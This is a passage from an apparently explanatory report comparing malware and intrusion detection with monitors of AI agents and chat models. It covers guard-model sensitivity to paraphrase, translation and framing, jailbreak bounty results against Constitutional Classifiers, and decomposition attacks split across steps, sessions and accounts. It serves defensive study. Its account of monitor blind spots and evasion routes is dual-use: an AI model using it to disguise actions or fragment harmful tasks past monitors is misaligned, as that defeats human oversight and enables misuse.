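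Real attempts to evade a monitor, like labelling errors, are rarely independent, because attackers can reuse a blind spot. Cohen expected virus writers to exploit detectors that raise an alarm when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Writers who know the threshold can keep a virus's activity below it, but the virus then has to spread more slowly.

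## Does rewording or disguise still defeat labelling?

How well a disguise works depends on what the labeller checks. An attacker can get past a labeller that checks for particular words or bytes by changing only those, but getting past one that checks what an action does means changing the action itself, and the attacker may lose its benefit. Researchers who build detectors for viruses and break-ins have been moving from surface features towards effects since the 1990s. There has been less progress with monitors that read language. The best ones give nearly the same verdicts however a user phrases a request in English, but smaller ones still change their verdicts when a request is paraphrased, translated or framed differently.

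### From byte patterns to system calls

Early detectors searched files for signatures, byte patterns taken from known malicious programs (malware). In *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2007), Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues write that signatures produce few false alarms, but that malware writers can defeat them by reordering instructions or replacing them with equivalent ones. The program then does the same thing with different bytes, much as the invoice assistant can make the same payment through a differently named tool.

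A program's requests to the operating system, known as system calls, are harder to disguise because the program can't open a file or send data without making one. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes a monitor that slides a window along a trace of a program's normal calls, stores every distinct sequence, and then looks for unfamiliar ones. With a window of three, the trace "open, read, map, map, open, read, map" contains four distinct sequences. If an attack changes the sixth call from "read" to "map", two of the five windows no longer match a stored sequence.

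To measure how unusual a new sequence $i$ is, the monitor finds the closest sequence in the set $N$ of normal ones:

$$d_{\min}(i) = \min_{j \in N} d(i,j)$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the number of positions at which the two sequences differ. The monitor raises an alarm when $d_{\min}$ reaches a chosen threshold.

Normal behaviour was very regular. The mail program sendmail made more than 1.5 million system calls while handling 112 test messages, but these contained only 1,318 distinct sequences of ten calls. The monitor detected all five successful intrusions that Hofmeyr and colleagues tried on three programs, although one produced only a weak signal in some runs. On a printing program in everyday use, it raised about one false alarm per 100 print jobs, and roughly half as many after training on twice as much data.

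Hofmeyr and colleagues ignored the arguments of each call, such as which file a program opened, because they wanted to test the simplest approach first. A monitor that records "payment" without the account number makes the same simplification.

### Why researchers added the arguments

Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (*The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, 2008) had expected behaviour to be harder to forge than data. But other researchers soon showed that an attack could imitate a program's normal sequence of system calls while using those calls to do harm. This became known as mimicry.

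Mimicry was limited because the attacker had to get their own code into the program and know what was normal on that particular computer. The second requirement was a real obstacle because normal behaviour varied a great deal between sites. Only 29% of the printing program's sequences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared at the University of New Mexico.

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues responded in 2006 by examining the arguments. Their monitor, which they describe in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, learns what each argument normally looks like for each program, including its length, its mix of characters and its structure. It combines these measurements into a probability that the call is abnormal and raises an alarm above 50%. On a standard set of recorded attacks, it did better on both error rates than a monitor that used sequences alone:

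| Monitor | Attacks missed, out of 25 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of calls | 3 | 208 |
| Arguments of each call | 0 | 39 |

The monitor also caught a real attack that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate mimicry. Reordering the calls would not have hidden it, because the monitor examined each call separately and the attack needed at least one call with abnormal arguments.

Mutz and colleagues say this result assumes that an attack shows up in the arguments and that those arguments differ substantially from normal ones. If an administrator sets permissions wrongly and someone uses the mistake to read secret files, the monitor can't detect it, since every call is normal. Likewise, a payment to a fraudster whose account number is already in the supplier records would look normal. An attacker could also imitate normal arguments, though Mutz and colleagues argue that using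 both monitors together would leave much less room for this.

### Resistance to which disguises?

By the mid-2000s, some researchers were trying to compare programs by what they do to a computer's memory, rather than by their instructions or calls. Christodorescu and colleagues built a detector of this kind in 2005, and Dalla Preda and colleagues later showed how to prove which disguises such a detector can handle.

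They judge a detector against a stated disguise $O$, which is a transformation that changes a program's form but preserves its malicious behaviour. Let $D(P,M)=1$ mean that the detector reports malware $M$ in program $P$. The detector is complete for $O$ if, for every $M$ and $P$,

$$P \text{ contains } O(M) \;\Rightarrow\; D(P,M)=1$$

It is sound for $O$ if the converse also holds, so that every report is correct. In agent terms, completeness means no false negatives and soundness means no false positives.

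To prove completeness, Dalla Preda and colleagues describe each program by its possible runs, $S(P)$, and then discard detail in two steps. A function $\alpha_r$ keeps only a selected part of the program. A second function, $\alpha_e$, removes the commands and keeps only their effects on variables and memory. A program contains undisguised malware $M$ if, for some selected part,

$$\alpha_e(S(M)) \subseteq \alpha_e(\alpha_r(S(P)))$$

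Everything the malware does to memory also happens somewhere in the program. If the malware is disguised, the detector also needs a function that discards what the disguise changes and keeps what makes the program malicious.

Like a good labeller, this further function has to give the same result for every disguised version of an act, but different results for harmful and harmless acts. Dalla Preda and colleagues proved that the 2005 detector is complete for several common disguises. The proof assumes that the tools it relies on make no mistakes, including the one that works out the order in which instructions can run. As with TRAC's guarantee, a real system may not meet that assumption. The framework also looks for variants of known malware. No detector can cover every possible disguise, for the reasons Cohen and Rice gave.

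A claim that a monitor "resists rewording" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of rewording. Guard models, the language models and classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, rarely come with this information.

### Reading the input as the receiver will

Another approach is to remove the disguise before the input reaches the monitor. In 2001, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed this for network traffic, where a monitor and the computer it protected could interpret the same ambiguous packets differently. A program on the route into the network, called a normaliser, rewrote or dropped ambiguous packets so that the monitor and the computer would reconstruct the same message. In *Malware normalization* (2005), Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues applied the idea to malicious programs. Their tool undoes a malware writer's disguises before a detector examines the code.

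This method suits tool calls well. A bank ignores the spaces in an account number, so a monitor should remove them before comparing the number with the supplier records. Li and colleagues' VIGIL already does something similar for file reads. Changing a destination's format sometimes defeated even the hardened versions of Aljumaily and colleagues' argument checks, because their normalisation was incomplete. In the safest design, the monitor would get the destination from the same code that the tool uses to interpret it, so that both would always use the same destination.

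Ordinary language has no such code to convert the manager's email into a standard form that keeps exactly what the manager agreed to. A monitor has to interpret the email, and it may do so differently from the agent or the recipient.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The most heavily tested monitors for disguised language protect chat models rather than agents. Anthropic built them to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The second classifier rescored the reply after every token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop the reply midway.

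The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model used this list to generate training examples. The researchers then paraphrased them, translated them and applied known attack styles, so the training data covered many wordings of the same content.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and paid for successes. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a domain. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

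### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Further testing showed that the design was weak when harmful meaning was spread through a text or depended on context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with its prompt. A sentence that looks harmless alone may be clearly harmful when read with the question it answers.

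The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. About 10% of traffic reached this second stage. As in auto mode, the second stage can't catch anything the first doesn't flag.

The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a probe as its first stage. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written so far. The probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score. If $\psi_t$ holds the activations from all the model's layers at token $t$, the score is

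$$z_t = \theta \cdot \psi_t + b$$

where training sets the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing.

Training the probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight the training error at each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so it is barely penalised for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which is appropriate because one alarm stops the whole reply.

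If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining them lets fewer attacks through.

The probe also comes close to the aim of traffic normalisation. It uses the protected model's representation of the text, so a disguise that the model has understood may be visible there even if another reader would miss it. Companies that rent a model usually can't use a probe, though.

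### What the attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative running cost |
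|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover, and nobody found a way to get all eight questions answered at the required level of detail.

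The cost clearly fell, but the drop in vulnerabilities is less certain because so few were found. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. Testing of the three newer systems found 8 vulnerabilities in a combined 993,000 queries, which makes a real improvement more likely. The comparison is still rough, because the researchers changed the questions, the payments and the guarded models between rounds.

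The result also depends on who attacks. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that got past the two-stage cascade and drew answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A low discovery rate per query shows that a disguise is hard to find, but it is weaker evidence of what happens after someone finds one.

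The refusal rate fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison suggests. They compare their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

### Disguise can make the model worse

Disguises can also make the answers an attacker wants less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two kinds of disguise on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without disguise, 49% with the first disguise and 32.3% with the second. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing with the first disguise and about 15% with the second.

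This helps defenders, because malware disguises normally leave a program working as before. But the two results differ so much that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce their performance less, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. Newer models may also cope with disguises better than Claude Opus 4.

An agent has less freedom to disguise its actions than its written answers. A person can decode an oddly written answer, but a bank's transfer tool accepts only a valid account number and amount. Whatever the agent writes beforehand, the final call has to be in a form that the tool can read, and a monitor can read it too.

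### Paraphrase and guard models

Ordinary variation in wording can cause errors without any attacker. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on a set of replies and paraphrases of them written by a small language model. Each guard model scored every version's safety from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line. The researchers counted the original replies that had at least one paraphrase on the other side of that line.

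Among replies that the guards had confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% flipped. Among those confidently scored as unsafe, 36% to 75% flipped to "safe", depending on the model. There are reasons to treat these higher rates with caution. A reply counted as flipped if just one of its several paraphrases changed the label, and figures such as exactly 50% and 75% suggest that the unsafe groups were small. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The same small model checked them for equivalence, and on a standard test only 64% of the pairs it accepted at the main setting were close enough in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to about 92% but rejected most of the genuine paraphrases.

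Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be more consistent. For each set of $n$ paraphrases, they chose a target score $\hat p$ and trained the model to reduce the average distance from it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

Using the paraphrases' average score as the target made the models more consistent partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and their accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target stays close to the less safe scores of the majority.

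| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

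The flip rates here weight the unsafe, ambiguous and safe groups equally. A labeller can give every wording the same label and still be wrong. ShieldGemma 2B became the most consistent of the six, but it was right only 49% of the time on a test with two possible answers.

The training carried over only partly to styles the models had not seen, such as legal language. Flips from "unsafe" to "safe" fell for all six models, but flips from "safe" to "unsafe" rose for three. Pinneri and Louizos studied natural variation and did not test the models against deliberate attempts to fool them.

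Framing can matter more than paraphrase. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added framing to replies that a language-model judge had already labelled correctly, leaving the harmful content unchanged. The most effective framing turned 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts (19.9%) into "safe". When the same judge was given unchanged replies again, only 0.5% of its verdicts changed. Commentary that made no new claim changed about 2% of verdicts for the two most vulnerable judges and at most 0.6% for the other language models. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the 19.9% is a poor guide to current ones.

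### Rewording the request to an agent

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) provide more recent evidence on agents in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards on 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe. They used six English rewordings and five translations of the users' requests, but kept every tool call and result identical so that the correct verdict stayed the same. They also tested a version that changed only the spacing, to measure how often a guard's verdict varies without any change in wording.

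In the control, where only the spacing differed, the open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts, so a raw flip rate would have made it look very sensitive to wording. With this noise subtracted, English rewording changed at most 1.4% of verdicts for any general-purpose guard. The rates were higher, at 1.8% and 3.5%, for two models built specifically to judge agents.

Translation had a larger effect. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating requests into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts after subtracting noise, compared with 4.4% for Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, while some smaller ones missed more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B caught only 54% of unsafe steps when requests were in English, and 7.4 percentage points fewer when they were in Amharic.

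Some cases differ greatly from the average. One guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed a particular hotel request in English, but 92% of the same steps when the request was in Turkish. A company with Turkish-speaking staff could find such a monitor unusable for certain tasks, even though its English test results looked fine.

The strongest guards' verdicts hardly changed across languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in either error rate in the three languages tested. But when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request entirely, Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so the rest of the trace was enough on this benchmark. The language results are therefore weak evidence about cases where the verdict depends on what the user agreed to, as it did in most of auto mode's misses.

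### Where the malware comparison breaks down

Some lessons from malware detection apply directly to agents. Recording the arguments of system calls blocked attacks that relied on those arguments being left out, and judging replies together with prompts seems to have blocked similar attacks in language. Normalisation, which converts equivalent actions to one standard form, should work for tool calls because, like machine instructions, they have a fixed meaning to the software that runs them.

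The comparison is weaker for free text. Dalla Preda and colleagues can define two programs as equivalent if they have the same effects on memory. No comparable definition exists for emails, so Pinneri and Louizos had to rely on a fallible model to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing.

Agents also lack the regularity that made system-call monitoring work. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to monitor programs such as sendmail because these programs do a few things repeatedly, whereas people's behaviour is varied and changes over time. An agent that writes new code for each task is more like a person in this respect. An assistant that only pays invoices might be regular enough to monitor this way.

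Attackers may also find it easier to study the monitors that guard agents. Forrest and colleagues thought differences between computers helped defenders, because an attacker who knew one site's normal behaviour would not know another's. Many companies now use the same few guard models, some of which anyone can download, so an attacker can practise in private and reuse whatever works.

### A test that would settle it

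The studies of guard models mostly vary a request or a reply. To test whether labels depend on an action's effect, researchers would need to vary how the action is written and confirm that its effect stays the same. Payments are a good place to start, because a test copy of the bank's ledger can show whether two differently written actions moved the same amount to the same account.

The researchers would publish the classes of disguise they used, as Dalla Preda and colleagues do for malware, and discard any disguised version that changed the ledger entry. They would compare false-negative rates before and after disguise at the same false-positive rate, and measure noise by making a trivial change, such as to spacing. They would also record how often the agent still completed the task, since a disguise that stops the payment is no threat.

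Testers should withhold some of the disguises from the monitor's developers. If the monitor does as well on those as on undisguised actions, its labels probably depend on the actions' effects. If it does well only on the disguises it was trained on, it has learned to recognise just those disguises, much as signature scanners recognised only known malware. Skilled attackers should then have a fixed number of hours to look for disguises outside the published classes.

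Approvals would need a different check, because no ledger records what a manager meant. The researchers could ask the managers which payments each reply covered and compare their answers with the monitor's labels.

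## Can a monitor see harm that is split into harmless steps?

A monitor could label every payment and approval correctly and still let a harmful plan through, because each action in the plan may be harmless on its own. Suppose the invoice assistant's company requires a director's signature on any payment above €10,000. An employee who wants to pay a friend's firm €12,000 without that signature asks the assistant for three payments of €4,000. The monitor correctly labels each as a payment below the limit, and all three go through.

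This is decomposition. The steps together achieve a harmful goal that none of them achieves alone. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it for a harmful goal $h$ and a user's requests $q_1,\ldots,q_k$:

$$\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i\Big) \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \not\models h \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $\models$ means "is enough to achieve".

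More accurate labels for single steps would not help, because a legitimate €4,000 payment gets the same label. But the trace contains all the payments, so a monitor that remembers the earlier ones can calculate the total.

Safety screens for training data can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that data that passed a screen could still make a model misaligned.

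### How US banks add up cash

US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and a long-standing rule covers customers who split a larger sum to stay below that limit. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. If a bank knows that one customer made three $4,000 deposits in a day, for example, it must treat them as a single $12,000 transaction.

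To apply the rule, a bank needs a record of the day's transactions across all its domestic branches, which the rule counts as one institution. The bank also has to know whose transactions they are and which amounts to add. The rule specifies cash in or cash out over one business day.

Detecting harm that is split into steps depends on who knows about all the steps. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, considered a case in which a customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the company knows about both. A monitor that reads one session at a time is in the position of one of those agents, while the AI provider, like the company, may have records of every session.

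Dollar amounts are easy to add up, but most of an agent's actions have no common unit. Someone has to decide which combinations of actions, such as reading a customer list, creating a file and sending an email, amount to harm. Formal rules can detect harmful chains of tool calls that someone has described in advance, as Kekatos and colleagues' rules did on recorded attacks. The alternative is to have a language model read the whole run and judge whether the actions together are harmful.

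### Monitors that read the whole run

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) tested sequential monitors, which reread the conversation as it grows and judge the requests together. The researchers split harmful agent tasks into harmless-looking sub-tasks, which people then checked. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harm harder to recognise, but even cheap models worked well as monitors.

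Their test accepted a flag at any point up to the request that made the harm possible. A monitor could therefore get full credit for flagging the opening message of a harmful run, before anyone had done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues built on the same tasks but also measured when the monitor raised the flag.

They describe a monitor by three choices. Its view is the part of the trace it reads, which may be one message or everything so far. Its timing, which they call cadence, determines when it gives a verdict, for example after every message or only after the agent's. Its scoring function turns what it has read into a suspicion score $\sigma_t$ from 1 to 10. If $C$ is the set of points at which the monitor gives a verdict and $\theta$ is the alarm threshold, the first flag comes at

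$$t^* = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta\}$$

A flag counts as well timed if $t^*$ falls inside the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the step that completes the goal. In one 72-message phishing run, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it sends out the stolen data.

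The benchmark has about 6,200 traces:

- 1,165 runs in which the user's requests arrive in pieces, half of them harmful
- 582 harmful runs with unrelated harmless requests mixed in
- 1,644 copies of harmful runs in which the agent refuses partway through
- 2,828 runs with a planted instruction, based on AgentDojo, in a third of which the agent ignores it

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Some were content-framed and judged whether the messages pointed to a harmful purpose, while others were action-framed and judged what the agent was doing. The table gives results for four of them, all running on the open model Gemma 4 26B. AUC is the probability that a random harmful run scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns give the share of harmful runs flagged at all and the share flagged inside the window, with at most 10%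 of harmless runs falsely flagged.

| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Flagged | In window | Planted instructions: AUC | Flagged | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only, judges the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole run, judges the content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Whole run, judges the action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out quotes from the run, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

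The content-framed monitor was slightly better than the action-framed one at separating harmful split tasks from harmless ones, but on planted instructions it was close to guessing. There are no further figures for planted instructions because the monitor flagged at least 63% of the harmless runs at every threshold. It did so because harmful and harmless runs in this test start from the same text, including the planted instruction, and differ only in whether the agent obeys. An operator might still want to know about an instruction that the agent ignored, but a monitor that stops the run each time will stop a lot of harmless work.

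By definition, no step in a decomposition achieves the harm alone, yet a monitor reading one message at a time flagged 78% of the harmful runs (top row). Many of the steps must therefore look suspicious by themselves. A more careful attacker would choose less suspicious steps, so the 93–96% figures for monitors with memory probably overstate how well they would do against such an attacker.

### Is an early flag a mistake?

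The best of these monitors placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful split tasks. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

In a decomposition attack the user is the attacker, so stopping the run early harms no honest person, and the 10% limit already accounts for disruption to harmless runs. Pramod and colleagues reply that very early flags are too disruptive for an agent that works on its own. The window itself is also debatable. In the phishing run, the agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14, eleven messages before the window opens, and a monitor that flagged the draft would get no credit. Language models chose where the windows open, and two different models picked exactly the same message on 67.5% of the 40 traces they both labelled. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the well-timed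 share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors checked.

The runs with refusals give a better reason to worry. In some of them, the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Action-framed monitors, which are instructed to judge the agent's action, still flagged 28–48% of these runs on most models. They seem to react partly to how the requests sound, which an attacker can change without changing the plan.

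Memory also costs money. If a run has $N$ messages of equal length and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

messages in total. For 72 messages that is 2,628, or about 36 times as many as reading each message once. The real difference is smaller when a monitor gives verdicts only on the agent's messages, and small models can keep the price down. On the main set of split tasks, the sequential monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even on a model with 2 billion parameters.

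Splitting the work among several agents creates the same difficulty, because each subagent's trace may contain only one harmless piece. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the trace of the agent that assigns the work, since it contains every request, but this works only if the operator controls that agent.

### Flags that come too late

A flag can also come too late to prevent the harm. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures this by marking three points in each unsafe run: where the risk first becomes visible, where the agent breaks a rule, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. The researchers trained a monitor to let the agent continue before the risk is visible, to prefer asking a question while an answer could still help, and to stop the agent once it is about to break the rule.

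They then compared monitors on 4,033 runs from five safety benchmarks. An unsafe run counts as "not stopped in time" if the monitor flagged it too late or not at all.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, 8B | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, 4B | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
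| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 75.6% | 51.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

Even strong general-purpose models failed to step in in time on about a fifth of unsafe runs. ShieldAgent missed very few, but it interrupted most of the honest work. These benchmarks cover many kinds of violation besides decomposition, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Pramod and colleagues'. Still, the two studies together suggest that adjusting the alarm threshold won't fix the timing, because lowering it produces more early flags and raising it leaves more harm unstopped.

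### When the steps are in different sessions

A sequential monitor that reads one run at a time starts each session with an empty record, while the person using the agent still has everything from the last session. That person can therefore split a malicious task across sessions. Mascellino (August 2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, reports that attackers' logs showed this in real use.

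One remedy is to keep an inventory for each user. In the system that Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose, experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks which components it contains. If $v_j$ is the list of ones and zeros for session $j$, the user's inventory is

$$V = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \cdots \vee v_m$$

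where $\vee$ means "or", so a component counts once it has appeared in any session. The system flags the user when the inventory holds a chosen share of the components for any listed attack. Repeated requests add nothing to it, and neither do sessions that produce none of the listed components.

On 336 test scenarios, checking each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and Isak and Dressman's inventory caught 75.0%. A simpler method, which gives a language model the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a memory across sessions rather than from the inventory, but the inventory held up better when many copies of the same messages filled the history.

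The cash rule starts from zero each business day, but components in this inventory never expire. Some of them are ordinary software, such as a login form or code that sends email, so a web developer could collect several over a year of honest work. The harmless scenarios in the test came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so they provide little evidence of how often the system would flag such a developer.

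The study covers only two kinds of harm, and the system can detect only attacks that experts have already broken into components. It also assumes that each attacker uses only one user ID.

### When nobody knows whose steps they are

An attacker who opens several accounts defeats any monitor that adds up activity by account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an early attempt to deal with this, tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations. The paper reports that the monitor reduced misuse, but attackers could still often get past it by splitting a harmful task into harmless steps.

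A later system groups requests by similarity and doesn't need to know who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe how it handles each new request:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding $e$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
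3. The system compares $e$ with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster of requests and finds the closest, $\arg\max_j \langle e, c_j\rangle$. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Comparing a request with the cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request, and few requests reach the last step. About 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

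With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81–87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Brown and colleagues report that the system keeps its advantage as harmless traffic grows very large, but that the gap narrows.

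The ordinary monitor did better here than we would expect if every step looked harmless. An attack made of many requests gives a monitor many chances to find one suspicious. The scoring is also lenient for both systems, because it counts an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even though the attacker may continue from another account.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in separate clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. They also found that the system caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to try variants of the same one from several accounts.

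Matching actions to the right actor is a serious problem in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic described a network that resold access to its models through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced accounts as they were banned. Two people can also share one identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks. A monitor that adds up activity by key would have mixed their actions with the victim's. In the same investigation, Anthropic's staff compared the methods and goals of several operators who seemed unconnected, each with their own tools and working methods, and concluded that they belonged to one operation. This approach resembles clustering but relies on human analysts.

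People lose their accounts when mistakes are made at this level. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for all kinds of violations. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine appeals. Most banned users never appealed, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many bans were mistaken overall.

No provider has the full record if the steps are split among several companies. The cash rule has the same limit, since it adds up transactions only within one institution. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but sharing findings after an investigation doesn't add up activity across companies as it happens.

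### What memory costs in privacy

Connecting a customer's requests over several weeks requires storing them. But many businesses had bought access with zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and replies once it has processed them.

Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data from these models to be kept for at least 30 days, on the grounds that some misuse can be detected only "across many requests". Customers objected, especially those in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many of them have rules on who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and that adding another company that stores their data means changing contracts and notifying their own customers.

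Under the new arrangement, the records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of activity and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the arrangement in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible businesses can meanwhile use the models with zero retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

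This should work well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to catch both. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker. Storing each company's records separately probably also makes it harder to recognise an attack spread across several companies' accounts. Until the new system is running, businesses with zero retention have no stored history to check, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to them.

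OpenAI chose to keep zero data retention and change how it detects misuse. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it acknowledges that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks may become visible only across several. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that OpenAI staff would have restricted access to the underlying content, and that the company planned to publish a technical paper in September. A narrow signal protects customers better than a stored transcript, but gives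 a reviewer less information for deciding whether a flag is a mistake.

### Making the steps truly harmless

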